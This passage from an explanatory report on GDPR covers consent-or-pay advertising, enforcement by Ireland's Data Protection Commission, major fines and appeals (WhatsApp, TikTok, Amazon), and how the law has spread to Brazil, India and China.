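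Meta could rely on the contract with its users only if it showed that the processing was objectively indispensable to the service. The Court doubted that personalised content met this test. SCL reports that the Court also held that Meta's legitimate interests could not justify personalised advertising without consent, even though advertising pays for Facebook. The ruling conflicts with an earlier decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. According to the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, the Commission had found that Meta did not have to rely on consent for processing under its terms of use.

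That left consent. A company's dominance does not invalidate consent, but it can make refusing harder. Users must be able to decline particular kinds of processing separately, such as the use of data from outside Facebook, without losing access to the service. The law firm Fieldfisher explains that Meta should offer those who decline an equivalent alternative, "if necessary, for an appropriate fee".

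Meta based a new business model on that phrase. In November 2023 it began offering Europeans Facebook and Instagram without adverts from €9.99 a month. People who did not pay had to consent to personalised advertising to keep using the services. Kuenzler, in *Meta's peculiar acumen*, also reads the judgment as allowing dominant networks to charge users who refuse. But the Court did not say when a fee is necessary or how much is appropriate, and a fee that most people will not pay leaves them with little choice.

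In Opinion 08/2024, adopted in April 2024, the EDPB found that large platforms would not, in most cases, obtain valid consent by offering only a choice between paying and accepting behavioural advertising. It encouraged them to add a free version with less intrusive adverts. The opinion did not cover smaller sites such as newspapers, for which losing advertising revenue may be a more serious problem. Contentpass (2025), which sells "consent or pay" systems to publishers, complained that publishers still faced legal uncertainty in many countries. The EDPB (2026) included general guidelines on the subject in its work programme for 2026 and 2027.

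The European Commission acted against Meta under a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules for the largest platforms. Fortune (2024) reports that when the Commission announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, Meta replied that its subscription followed "the direction of the highest court in Europe". According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for breaking the DMA by not offering a service that used less personal data.

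The decision covered only March to November 2024, as SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* explains. By the end of that period, Meta had cut its prices and introduced a free option with less personalised adverts. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission did not evaluate this version and that Meta is challenging the decision in court.

The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) criticised the November 2024 version because the new option appeared late in the sequence of screens and was unclearly described. Meta then agreed to change the choice again. According to the European Commission (2025), from January 2026 users would be able to choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised adverts and sharing less for adverts with more limited personalisation. The Commission planned to collect evidence on how this worked in practice. Data minimisation,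 which the Court applied to Meta in the Schrems case, still protects users who accept full personalisation.

A German consumer association has challenged Facebook's old slogan that it "is and remains free", and the pending case could also affect how Meta describes this choice. The CJEU's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026) summarises the non-binding opinion that Advocate General Laila Medina gave on 19 November 2026. She argued that consumers pay for a service when they have to provide personal data for commercial use. If the judges agree, companies could not call such services free under consumer law, but the GDPR would still determine whether users' consent is valid.

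## Enforcement: lead authorities, fines and court appeals

If Marta thinks a company has misused her data, she can complain free of charge to the data protection authority where she lives or works, or where the infringement happened. The authority can reprimand the company, order it to change or stop its processing, and fine it. But if the company operates in several EU countries, another country's authority usually takes charge of the case.

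### A complaint that ends up in Dublin

Under the one-stop-shop, a company with offices across the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. That is normally the country where it has its central administration, or where it makes its decisions about personal data if that is somewhere else. Meta, Google, TikTok, LinkedIn and Microsoft have their main EU establishments in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their lead authority. If a user in Madrid complains to the Spanish authority about Instagram, that authority forwards the complaint to the DPC and remains the user's point of contact.

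The *Annual Report 2025* of the Data Protection Commission (DPC) counts 1,927 cross-border complaints since May 2018 for which the DPC was the lead authority, 67% of them lodged in other countries. Of the 208 that the DPC concluded in 2025, it settled 163 amicably, for example by getting the company to answer an access request, and issued decisions in only six.

In one of the six, Microsoft had closed a user's account and then deleted the data in it, although the user had already asked for a copy. The DPC sent a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, meaning those in countries where the company has an office, where the processing substantially affects people, or where someone has complained. One objected, so the DPC worked out a new draft with that authority. Everyone accepted it, and Microsoft received a reprimand and an order to clarify its policies. The WhatsApp case was much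 harder to settle.

### WhatsApp, from inquiry to fine

The DPC opened an inquiry in December 2018, after complaints from users and non-users of WhatsApp, into whether the company told people enough about how it used their data. Non-users were affected because the app could read its users' phone address books, which also list people who have never installed it. In December 2020 the DPC sent its draft decision to the other authorities, proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million.

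The authorities concerned have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection" to a draft. The lead authority can then change its draft or, if it disagrees with the objections, refer the dispute to the EDPB, where the national authorities first try to decide it by a two-thirds majority. In the WhatsApp case, eight authorities objected to the DPC's draft, and the DPC referred the dispute in June 2021. The following month the EDPB found further infringements and told the DPC to raise the fine. The DPC had to comply, and its final decision fined WhatsApp €225 million.

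WhatsApp challenged the DPC's decision in Ireland and asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's decision. In December 2022, the General Court refused to hear the case because it regarded the EDPB's decision as an intermediate step. It said WhatsApp could challenge only the final Irish decision, before an Irish court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) reversed this on 10 February 2026. The Court held that the EDPB's decision directly affected WhatsApp because it had definitively settled the disputed points and left the DPC no discretion over them. It sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether WhatsApp had broken the rules. More than seven years after the inquiry began, no court had ruled on whether the company's privacy information was good enough.

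WhatsApp welcomed the judgment and called the EDPB an "unelected authority", according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). The complaint is partly fair, because a company should be able to ask a court to overturn the findings that determine its fine. But companies can now challenge the same case in two court systems, which may slow it down.

The DPC has gone to court against the EDPB too. In December 2022 the EDPB ordered it to investigate afresh how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp handled special category data. The DPC argued that the EDPB could settle disputes about a draft decision but not order new inquiries. The General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025, according to the DPC's records. Other authorities can therefore object to an investigation's narrow scope as well as its conclusions. This limits how far a lenient lead authority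 could protect a company, but a wider investigation takes longer.

### The 4% ceiling

Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines. The higher one covers violations of the principles in Article 5, of people's rights and of the rules on sending data abroad. For a company with a worldwide annual turnover of T, it is

maximum fine = the larger of €20 million and 0.04 × T.

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. If Marta's shoe company has a turnover of €50 million, 4% is €2 million, so the ceiling is €20 million. If the turnover is €10 billion, the ceiling is €400 million. For other duties, such as keeping data secure and reporting breaches on time, both figures are halved, to €10 million or 2%.

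The maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole corporate group. WhatsApp belonged to Facebook, which had worldwide revenue of about $86 billion in 2020, so the maximum was about $3.4 billion. The €225 million fine, about $265 million at the time, was roughly 8% of the maximum.

Authorities rarely impose fines near the maximum, because a fine must be proportionate as well as effective and dissuasive. They consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the organisation acted intentionally or negligently, and what it did afterwards. In 2025 the DPC fined the City of Dublin Education and Training Board €125,000 over malware on a website that held the data of about 13,000 student grant applicants. The board had waited more than two years to tell the applicants. But it accepted the findings, apologised and improved its security without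 waiting for an order, so the DPC set the fine well below the range it had proposed.

### Billions from a handful of cases

National authorities issued fines worth €1.15 billion in 2025, according to the EDPB (2026). Four fines by the DPC made up about 46% of that total, almost all of it from a €530 million penalty against TikTok. The EDPB's register gained 414 cross-border cases that year, and authorities started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, of which 572 led to final decisions.

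The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) put total fines since May 2018 at €7.1 billion across the European Economic Area and the UK. The ten largest fines made up about €4.6 billion of this, and Ireland's regulator imposed eight of them.

| Country | Total fines, May 2018 to January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ireland | €4.04 billion |
| France | €1.13 billion |
| Luxembourg | €747 million |
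| Netherlands | €350 million |
| Italy | €277 million |
| Germany | €137 million |
| Spain | €135 million |
| Portugal | €6.9 million |
| Slovakia | €0.7 million |
| Estonia | €0.01 million |

These totals are a poor measure of how active each authority is. Slovakia's authority issued many small fines in 2025 and Portugal's issued only two, yet Portugal's total since 2018 is more than nine times as high. Luxembourg ranked third almost entirely because of one fine on Amazon. Ireland's total reflects where technology companies have their headquarters, because the Slovak authority, however strict, cannot take over a case against Meta.

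The figures are also not fully comparable. DLA Piper warns that the French total may include fines under separate cookie rules, and that some authorities keep fines confidential. Denmark's authority can only recommend a fine, so the survey counts the fines that Danish courts impose. The survey includes the large Irish fines that companies are still contesting, but leaves out a €3 million Estonian fine under appeal, which is why Estonia's total is so small.

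### Amazon's fine falls, TikTok's orders go back

Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over its targeted advertising. A Luxembourg court upheld the fine in March 2025, but a higher court annulled it a year later because of problems with fault and proportionality.

In December 2023, while Amazon's case was under way, the Court of Justice ruled that an authority may fine a controller only if the controller broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A controller that did not know it was breaking the law can still be fined if it should have known. An authority must therefore establish fault as well as a violation before it can impose a fine, and then justify the amount. Both grounds for annulling Amazon's fine concern the penalty, so the annulment does not mean that Amazon's advertising was lawful.

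Without Amazon's fine, DLA Piper's total of GDPR fines would fall to about €6.4 billion, and Luxembourg would drop from third to 27th of the 31 countries in its survey. An Italian court has also annulled a fine on OpenAI.

The TikTok case has had a more mixed result. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, so that companies cannot escape its rules by moving the data. TikTok stored European users' data in places such as Singapore and the United States, but staff in China could access it remotely. The DPC treated this access as a transfer to China and found in April 2025 that TikTok had not shown that the data would have protection there essentially equivalent to the EU's. It fined the company €530 million and ordered it to comply within six months or suspend the transfers.

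TikTok had told the inquiry that it kept no European users' data on servers in China. It then discovered that some had been stored there and told the DPC in April 2025. The DPC opened a second inquiry in July.

TikTok asked the Irish High Court to suspend the orders during its appeal, arguing that compliance would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. The court agreed in November 2025, on condition that TikTok told its users more about the transfers. RTÉ reports that the Supreme Court kept the suspension in place until the High Court ruled on the appeal in June 2026.

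The High Court upheld the DPC's findings, as Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* (2026) explains. The accountability principle required TikTok to show that the data were adequately protected. The DPC could rely on gaps in TikTok's assessment and did not have to study Chinese law itself. TikTok also lost on transparency. Its October 2021 privacy policy had not named China as a destination, and the court rejected the argument that adding such details would make a notice less concise. A later version of the policy included them in clear language.

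But the court also found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law, and had dismissed TikTok's new privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, without saying why. These mistakes did not affect the findings, but they might have affected the orders, so the court cancelled the orders and told the DPC to reconsider them.

*The Next Web* reported that this judgment left the €530 million fine standing (*Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). But the judge ruled separately on the fines on 30 June (Mulcahy, 2026, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner*), so the earlier ruling was not his final decision on what TikTok has to pay.

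### The dispute over the Irish authority

Max Schrems's organisation noyb, which files many complaints and campaigns for stricter enforcement, calculated that only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. It also criticises how little Ireland has collected from the fines imposed there.

The first figure is hard to interpret because many complaints are unfounded or end with the company doing what the person wanted. The DPC says that most of the access complaints it receives stem from another dispute, such as one with an employer. One fine can also cover a practice that affected millions of people. A low share of fines is therefore compatible with good enforcement, although it gives companies less reason to fear being caught.

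By January 2026, companies had paid about €20 million of more than €4 billion in Irish fines, or roughly 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). The state had collected €815,000 of the €1.55 billion imposed in 2023. By September, total fines had risen to about €4.5 billion, but companies had still paid barely €20 million (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026).

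The Data Protection Commission (DPC) replies that it cannot legally collect the money any faster. Under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it. If the company appeals, the DPC must wait for the outcome. Otherwise, it asks the Circuit Court to confirm the fine and then gives the company 28 days to pay. The money goes to the Irish state, so the DPC gains nothing from large fines or quick payment. In 2025 it collected one fine, the €125,000 from the Dublin education board.

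Large companies usually appeal. In November 2026 Google challenged a €403 million fine over its use of location data (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026), and a week later Tinder challenged an €11 million fine (The Irish Times, *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, 2026). Even a failed appeal postpones payment for years, so companies have a reason to appeal whatever their chances.

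The appeals have also raised basic questions about Irish procedure. The DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024 for analysing users' behaviour and targeting adverts at them without a valid legal basis. Before the High Court could hear the main appeal, it had to deal with preliminary questions, such as how closely a court should review the DPC's decisions and whether a company may bring new evidence. *Linkedins 3,5 miljardersböter prövas direkt i högsta instans* (Colliander, 2026) reports that both sides then appealed and the Supreme Court agreed to take the case directly. Two years after the fine, the Irish courts had not yet considered whether LinkedIn broke the law.

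The DPC told journalists that many other fines depended on the WhatsApp case, according to TheStory.ie. But when Meta persuaded the High Court to pause one of its appeals until the EU courts had decided that case, the DPC challenged the pause, and the Court of Appeal lifted it in May 2025.

Some investigations take years for reasons other than court delays. In 2018 someone asked Meta for data that its download tools did not provide, and Meta refused. The DPC issued a preliminary draft decision on the resulting complaint in October 2025, seven years after the request. Meta challenged the draft in court, arguing that the DPC could not use one person's complaint to impose measures and fines on behalf of users in general. It lost in May 2026 (The Irish Times, *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine*, 2026). The DPC must still send the case to the other authorities before it can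 issue a final decision, which Meta can then appeal.

The DPC also says fines are only part of its work. It counted 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, in which it advised organisations or questioned them about their plans, often before they began processing. Of these, 498 concerned multinational technology. In September 2025 a television programme reported that a company was selling precise location data from Irish phones. The DPC identified the company and got it to suspend processing Irish users' location data before the end of the year, far sooner than it could have concluded a formal inquiry.

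That is an advantage, but outsiders cannot easily judge supervision as a whole. The number of engagements does not show how many companies changed their plans, or whether the DPC accepted too little from them. A published decision, even one still being challenged in court, at least sets out the facts and the reasoning for others to examine.

The DPC received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, partly because people now use AI tools to write complaints. Its budget rose by about €1 million to €29 million, and it ended the year with 295 staff.

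Other authorities pushed up some of Ireland's fines, so their size is not good evidence of the DPC's strictness. In the WhatsApp case, the final fine was at least four and a half times what the DPC had proposed. The DPC's draft decision on Meta's data transfers to the United States included no fine, but the EDPB required one, and in 2023 the DPC fined Meta a record €1.2 billion. The low collection rate is not good evidence of leniency either, because the DPC cannot make a court confirm a fine. It is fairer to criticise the DPC for the pace of its investigations, which a new EU law is meant to speed up.

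### Deadlines from April 2027

Regulation 2025/2518 sets common procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases. It entered into force in January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027. Until then, national procedures differ on basic points such as what a complaint must contain and whether the person who complained can comment before a decision.

Under the regulation, an investigation should normally take no more than 15 months. The lead authority can take another 12 months for the most complex cases, while simple ones should take no more than 12 months. Every authority will require the same basic information before accepting a cross-border complaint. If the company has already fixed the problem and the person who complained does not object, the authorities can close the case early. In contested cases, both sides will be able to comment on preliminary findings. The lead authority will have to send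 the other authorities a summary of the main issues early on, so that they can raise disagreements about the scope of an investigation before it is almost finished.

These rules would have made a large difference to the complaint about access to Meta's data, which took seven years to reach a preliminary draft. They might have changed less in the WhatsApp case, where the DPC took two years to produce its draft. That is longer than the normal limit but within the 27 months allowed for the most complex cases. The earlier exchange with other authorities might have prevented some of the eight objections, but a summary would not necessarily have settled the authorities' disagreements about the law and the size of the fine.

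The regulation sets no deadlines for courts. The inquiry into WhatsApp and the dispute between the authorities took less than three years in total, and the litigation has already lasted longer. If investigations finish sooner but companies keep appealing, the DPC may just end up with more unpaid fines.

### Compensation without waiting for an authority

People can also sue without first getting a decision from an authority. Article 82 entitles anyone who suffers damage from a GDPR violation to compensation from the controller or processor responsible. Unlike a fine, this compensation goes to the person harmed.

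Financial loss is often small or hard to prove, so most disputes are about distress. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that fear or annoyance can count as damage, but that people must prove they felt it and that the violation caused it. Individual awards are likely to stay low. According to DLA Piper, Ireland's Supreme Court has called the prospects of significant compensation for distress alone "very, very modest".

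For a company, the number of claimants matters more than the size of each award. In a 2024 case about data copied from Facebook profiles, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for someone who had merely lost control over their data. Few people would hire a lawyer for €100, but if a million users won that amount in a group claim, the company would owe €100 million. Countries have different procedures for group claims and for funding them from outside, so the risk depends partly on where the users live.

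Such claims can put pressure on a company whose lead authority is slow, and Uber drivers are attempting this on a larger scale with their collective action. Claims work less well against violations that cause no provable damage. If Marta's shoe app keeps her clicks for ten years without a good reason and nobody misuses them, she may have no damages to claim, and an authority would still have to stop the practice.

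## How the GDPR spread, and what other countries changed

Other countries have kept copying the GDPR despite the slow appeals in Ireland. Of the 14 jurisdictions that Cullen International (2026) compared, only the United States has no national data protection law. The GDPR binds some foreign companies directly and gives foreign governments a commercial reason to pass similar laws. A treaty also extends related rules beyond Europe, and some companies apply European standards to all their customers.

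### Companies abroad that serve people in the EU

Article 3 extends the GDPR to foreign companies that serve or monitor people in the EU. The service can be free, and the people need not be EU citizens, so a Brazilian student in Lisbon has the same rights as her Portuguese neighbours. The GDPR does not apply to a bank in Taiwan that serves only the Taiwanese market, even if some of its customers there are German citizens.

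The company must be targeting people in the EU. Prices in euros, delivery to EU countries and adverts aimed at an EU country all suggest that it wants European customers. Having a website that someone in Paris can open is not enough. A Turkish website that prints family photo albums, takes payment in euros and posts the albums to France and Germany has to follow the GDPR for those orders. An American news app for the US market does not have to follow it just because a subscriber reads the news on holiday in Rome.

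Monitoring can also happen offline. If an American consultancy tracks phones through a French shopping centre to advise on its layout, the GDPR applies. A foreign company in this position must usually appoint a representative in the EU. If it has no establishment there, it has no lead authority, so it may have to answer to several national authorities.

Companies based in the EU must follow the GDPR for customers everywhere. A French firm that runs a car-sharing app only in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia owes its users the same duties it would owe users in Lyon.

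Article 3 therefore applies the law to many companies outside the EU, but an authority may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or money in the EU. Article 3 also does not protect a Kenyan who buys from a Kenyan shop. She needs a Kenyan law for that, and the EU has a way to encourage her government to pass one.

### Adequacy, and how Brazil got it

Once the Commission has adopted an adequacy decision for a country, companies can send personal data there without extra safeguards. Suppose Marta's shoe company hires a call centre in São Paulo. Before the Commission adopted its decision for Brazil in January 2026, the company would normally have signed standard contract clauses for the transfer and assessed whether Brazilian law undermined them, the kind of assessment TikTok failed over China. Now it doesn't need to do either.

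The test is whether the other country protects data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026), which recognises Brazil as meeting this test, explains that a country need not replicate EU rules point by point. The European Commission looks at the system as a whole, including how well it works in practice and how easily the state can access the data.

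Brazil passed its general data protection law, the LGPD, in 2018. The country created a data protection authority, the ANPD, in 2019 and made it independent in 2022. The Commission published a draft adequacy decision for Brazil in September 2025 and asked the EDPB for its opinion, which does not bind the Commission. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) found Brazil's principles and individual rights closely aligned with the GDPR but raised some doubts. The LGPD does not clearly oblige companies to assess the risks of dangerous processing unless the ANPD asks them to. It lets them withhold some information as a commercial or industrial secret. It also exempts processing done exclusively for public safety, defence, state security or criminal investigations, although Brazil's Supreme Court has narrowed that exemption.

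The Commission adopted the decision on 26 January 2026. In it, the Commission interprets the exception for secrets narrowly and says that companies may not use it as a blanket ground for refusal. The Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion about Austrian law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Commission will review the decision after four years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data* (2026).

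Brazil recognised the EU's law in return (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). The EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, called the result the world's largest area for safe data flows, with more than 670 million people (European Interest, *The EU and Brazil agree to create the biggest area*).

Brazil could do this because the LGPD has its own adequacy test. Many other countries have copied the test, but they do not necessarily agree with the EU about which countries pass, as the Atlantic Council's *More than Adequate* (2023) points out. The United States has taken advantage of this. Inside Privacy's *Roundup of Cross-Border Data Transfer Developments* reports that the US has signed trade and data deals with three Asia-Pacific countries, including Indonesia. In July 2025 Indonesia agreed to recognise American data protection as adequate under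 Indonesian law, even though the US has no general national privacy law. The adequacy test, which Europe designed to spread its own standards, can therefore also help companies from countries that have not adopted them.

Adequacy is valuable, but few countries receive it. *Global data privacy 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) lists the 11 adequacy decisions made under the 1995 directive that the Commission confirmed in January 2024. They cover Argentina, Canada, Israel, New Zealand, Switzerland, Uruguay, Andorra and several small islands. Under the GDPR, the Commission has also recognised Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Brazil, as well as American companies that join a special framework. More than 100 other countries have data privacy laws but no adequacy decision. Some may hope for one, but the Commission has limited capacity to assess them, so that hope is unlikely to fully explain their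 laws.

A country can also lose its status. The Court of Justice struck down earlier arrangements with the US in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. A challenge to the current arrangement failed in 2025, as Arthur Cox's *Data transfers in 2025* reports.

### A treaty that still needs four states

Countries outside Europe can join Convention 108, the Council of Europe treaty from 1981, and Argentina, Senegal and Uruguay are among those that have. In 2018 the Council of Europe opened an updated version, Convention 108+, for signature. It adds duties similar to the GDPR's, such as reporting serious data breaches, and lets people learn the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them.

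The updated treaty is not yet in force because it needs 38 ratifications, and Moldova's in May 2026 was only the 34th (Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026)). In May 2025, when the total was 33, the Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf thought the remaining five states might ratify that year. By June 2026, only Moldova had done so (Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026)).

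Under the GDPR's recitals, the Commission should take membership of Convention 108 into account when it assesses a country, so joining can be a step towards adequacy, but it is not required. Brazil has only observer status on the treaty's committee.

### One standard for every customer

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the EU's ability to regulate markets around the world without other countries' agreement the "Brussels effect". She developed the idea in a 2020 book. The effect depends on five conditions. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make strict ones. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving elsewhere, and it must be impractical or too expensive for them to treat European customers differently from everyone else.

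The GDPR clearly meets some of these conditions. The European Economic Area has about 458 million relatively prosperous people, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Each country and region takes its own path* notes, and few large companies would give up those customers. A company cannot avoid the GDPR by moving its headquarters to Texas, because Article 3 depends on where the customers are. The last condition is the weakest, because software can treat people differently according to their country.

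To see when a company will apply one standard everywhere, suppose Marta's shoe company is American and also sells to customers in Texas. Running a separate data system for Texans would cost €1 million a year. Giving them the same button for downloading their data costs only €50,000, so the company gives it to everybody. But asking Texans for consent before tracking them would lose the company €3 million in advertising revenue, so it builds the separate system and tracks them without asking. On these invented numbers, the Brussels effect spreads only the parts of the GDPR that are cheap to extend and don't threaten the company's income.

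Companies' responses in 2018 fit this pattern. Microsoft said it would extend the GDPR's main individual rights to consumers worldwide. Facebook, which earned nearly all its money from advertising, moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from terms of service with its Irish company to terms with its American one, which put them outside the GDPR's reach. Some American newspapers blocked European readers. Meta later responded to European rulings by introducing its ad-free subscription for Europeans, which it did not offer worldwide.

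The study of more than 110,000 websites provides some broader evidence for the effect, since it found fewer connections to outside vendors even on sites with audiences outside the EU. Small sites may find it easier to use one setting for all visitors than to sort them by country, whereas Facebook has the resources to sort them. But when a website drops a tracker for everyone, its foreign visitors don't gain an enforceable right, and the site can bring the tracker back at any time.

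Bradford also describes a legal version of the effect. A company that already follows European rules has less reason to oppose similar ones in its own country, and may want its local competitors to bear the same costs. Governments then have a tested text to copy. CEPA, a Washington think tank that maps the GDPR's influence, adds that many countries share Europe's concerns about privacy and want to keep data flowing to and from Europe. Albania's law of December 2024 states that it aligns with the GDPR, but Albania also wants to join the EU and would have to adopt the GDPR anyway.

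### Counting the laws

The most widely used count of data privacy laws is by Greenleaf, who has published a global survey every two years since 2011. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025) covers the period from Sweden's 1973 law, the first national one, to March 2025. An average of 3.3 countries a year passed their first data privacy law over that period, rising to 5.4 a year since 2020. By November 2025, Greenleaf (2025) had raised the total to 174 by adding Djibouti and Gambia, though Gambia's bill still needed the president's assent.

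The total depends on what counts as a law and as a country. Greenleaf includes laws that cover only the private sector, such as Singapore's, or only the public sector, such as Yemen's. Simpson reports in *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* that the IAPP found data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions, covering about 80% of the world's population. About a year earlier, Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey had reported laws in 144 countries in an article about the same directory, *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*. Countries did not pass 35 new laws in that year, so the two figures must count different things.

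The content of the laws is better evidence of the Brussels effect than either total. At 5.4 first laws a year, only about 28 of Greenleaf's 172 countries passed theirs in 2020 or later, so most had one before the GDPR could have influenced them much. Many countries have since rewritten their laws, and Greenleaf (2025) concludes in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions now matter more than first laws. He also considers the GDPR's influence still dominant.

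It is hard to say how much the GDPR has influenced other countries' laws. Greenleaf called CEPA's map "just ignorant" about Africa and Latin America and thought it underestimated the GDPR's reach elsewhere too. Another commentator warned against assuming that every country protecting its people's data does so because of the GDPR. Both may be right, since a government can decide for domestic reasons to pass a privacy law and then take most of the wording from Europe. Fahey writes in *Global Data Governance* that few besides Europe want binding law on AI, privacy or content moderation, but for privacy that is difficult to reconcile with the 174 countries that have privacy laws.

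### Similar principles, different exceptions

The table below compares five of these laws in simplified form. The rows for India and the United Kingdom reflect India's 2025 Rules and Britain's 2025 Act.

| Country | Purpose | Minimisation | Notice and access | Automated decisions | State exemptions | Enforcing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No reuse incompatible with the stated purpose | Minimum necessary | Notice; full answer to a request within 15 days | Right to request a review | Public safety, defence, state security, criminal investigations; courts have narrowed these | ANPD, an independent authority |
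| India | The purpose the person consented to, or a use listed in the Act | Consent covers only necessary data | Itemised notice; summary of data and names of recipients | No individual right; designated large companies must check their algorithms | Government can exempt its agencies | Data Protection Board, whose members the government appoints |
| China | Clear, reasonable and directly related to the processing | Smallest scope needed | Notice; right to a copy | Right to an explanation and to refuse decisions with a major impact | Law covers agencies but lets them withhold notice for secrecy or to perform their duties | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
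| United Kingdom | As in the GDPR, plus a list of uses that count as compatible | As in the GDPR | Notice; access after a reasonable and proportionate search | Generally allowed with safeguards; stricter for special category data | National security, defence, crime and others | Information Commissioner's Office, which the 2025 Act replaces with a commission |
| South Korea | Stated purpose, with limited compatible reuse | Minimum necessary, and the controller must prove it | Notice; access normally within 10 days | Right to refuse or to get an explanation | National security analysis largely exempt | Personal Information Protection Commission |

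The countries in the table differ least on purpose and minimisation. All of them make companies choose a purpose and limit the data to what that purpose requires. They differ more on when a company needs consent, how they treat public data, and who can make the state obey the law.

### Brazil: close to the original, with more legal bases

Brazil's LGPD has ten legal bases, compared with six in the GDPR. The extra ones cover research, legal proceedings, health care and "credit protection". A Brazilian credit-scoring agency therefore has a legal basis written for its industry, whereas the German credit agency SCHUFA has to rely on more general ones and may also need an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR.

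The LGPD also differs from the GDPR on automated decisions. If a Brazilian bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant can ask for a review and for clear information about the criteria. If the bank withholds that information as a trade secret, the ANPD can audit the system for discrimination. But the law does not forbid the automated decision in advance, and since a presidential veto in 2019 it has not required a human to do the review, so a second program could do it.

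The Commission still considered this similar to Article 22. It pointed out that a controller with a direct relationship to someone in the EU will typically make any automated decision about them, and the GDPR binds that controller directly. That is a reasonable answer for Marta, but it doesn't help a Brazilian who wants a person to reconsider her loan. An adequacy decision concerns data that arrive from Europe, so it can leave gaps in protection for people whose data don't.

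### India: consent, and data people made public

India's parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and the government issued the detailed Rules in November 2025. Under those Rules, companies' main duties apply from May 2027.

The Act allows processing with consent or for a list of "legitimate uses", including state benefits, medical emergencies and some employment purposes. It has no general legal basis for contracts or legitimate interests. Suppose a shoe shop wants to find out which customers return the most shoes so that it can offer them better advice. In Europe it could argue that it has a legitimate interest, which it would have to weigh against its customers' interests, while in India it would normally need their consent.

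That puts more weight on a choice people often make carelessly, as the research on cookie banners showed, even though the approach sounds stricter. The Act does limit what consent can permit. In its example, a telemedicine app asks for a patient's phone contacts. Even if she agrees, her consent does not cover them, because the app does not need them to provide medical advice.

India also created a new kind of company, the consent manager, to make the choices easier. It registers with the Data Protection Board and runs a platform where people can give, review and withdraw consent for many companies. It must act in their interest and must not be able to read the data that passes through it. Privacy Laws & Business calls this the most original innovation among recent laws, but said in August 2026 that it remained to be seen how the role would work in practice.

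The Act does not apply to personal data that someone has made public herself, or that another person had to publish by law. It gives the example of a blogger who posts personal information on social media. Brazil and China also relax their rules for public data, but not as much. In Brazil, a company does not need consent to use data that a person has manifestly made public, but it still needs a legitimate and specific purpose and must respect her rights. China allows processing "within a reasonable scope" unless the person refuses, and requires her consent if it would have a major effect on her. Under the GDPR, all the usual duties still apply to personal data that are public. The difference matters for anyone who copies large parts of the web, including AI developers.

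India's government can exempt any of its agencies from the Act for reasons such as security or public order. It also appoints the members of the board that would judge its conduct. The Rules require companies to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year so that the state can ask for them, whereas a European reader would expect minimisation to shorten that period.

### China: strict on companies, generous to the state

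China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is strict on paper. Companies must collect the smallest amount of data their purpose needs and get separate consent for sensitive data. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover, compared with 4% under the GDPR. Unlike the GDPR, the law does not let companies rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for processing data. It bans them from using automated decisions to set unreasonably different prices, a response to complaints that shopping and travel apps were charging loyal customers more. Companies that use profiles for marketing must also offer a non-personalised option or an easy way to refuse.

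The law also covers state agencies and limits them to their legal powers, but they need not tell people about the processing if the law requires secrecy or if notice would hinder their work. Other laws go further, such as the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations to support intelligence work. The Cyberspace Administration, which leads enforcement, also oversees online censorship and is not independent of the government. People in China may therefore have good protection against commercial apps but very little against the police.

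China also controls exports of personal data. Companies can export it through a government security assessment, a standard contract or a certification. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) reports that the certification route is now complete and that China eased the thresholds in 2024. The standard contract resembles the EU's, but the export rules also serve national security, and China reserves the strictest assessment for the largest or most sensitive transfers. The law firm DLA Piper suggests that the regulator has moved from educating companies about these rules to punishing violations.

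### Britain's looser rule on automated decisions

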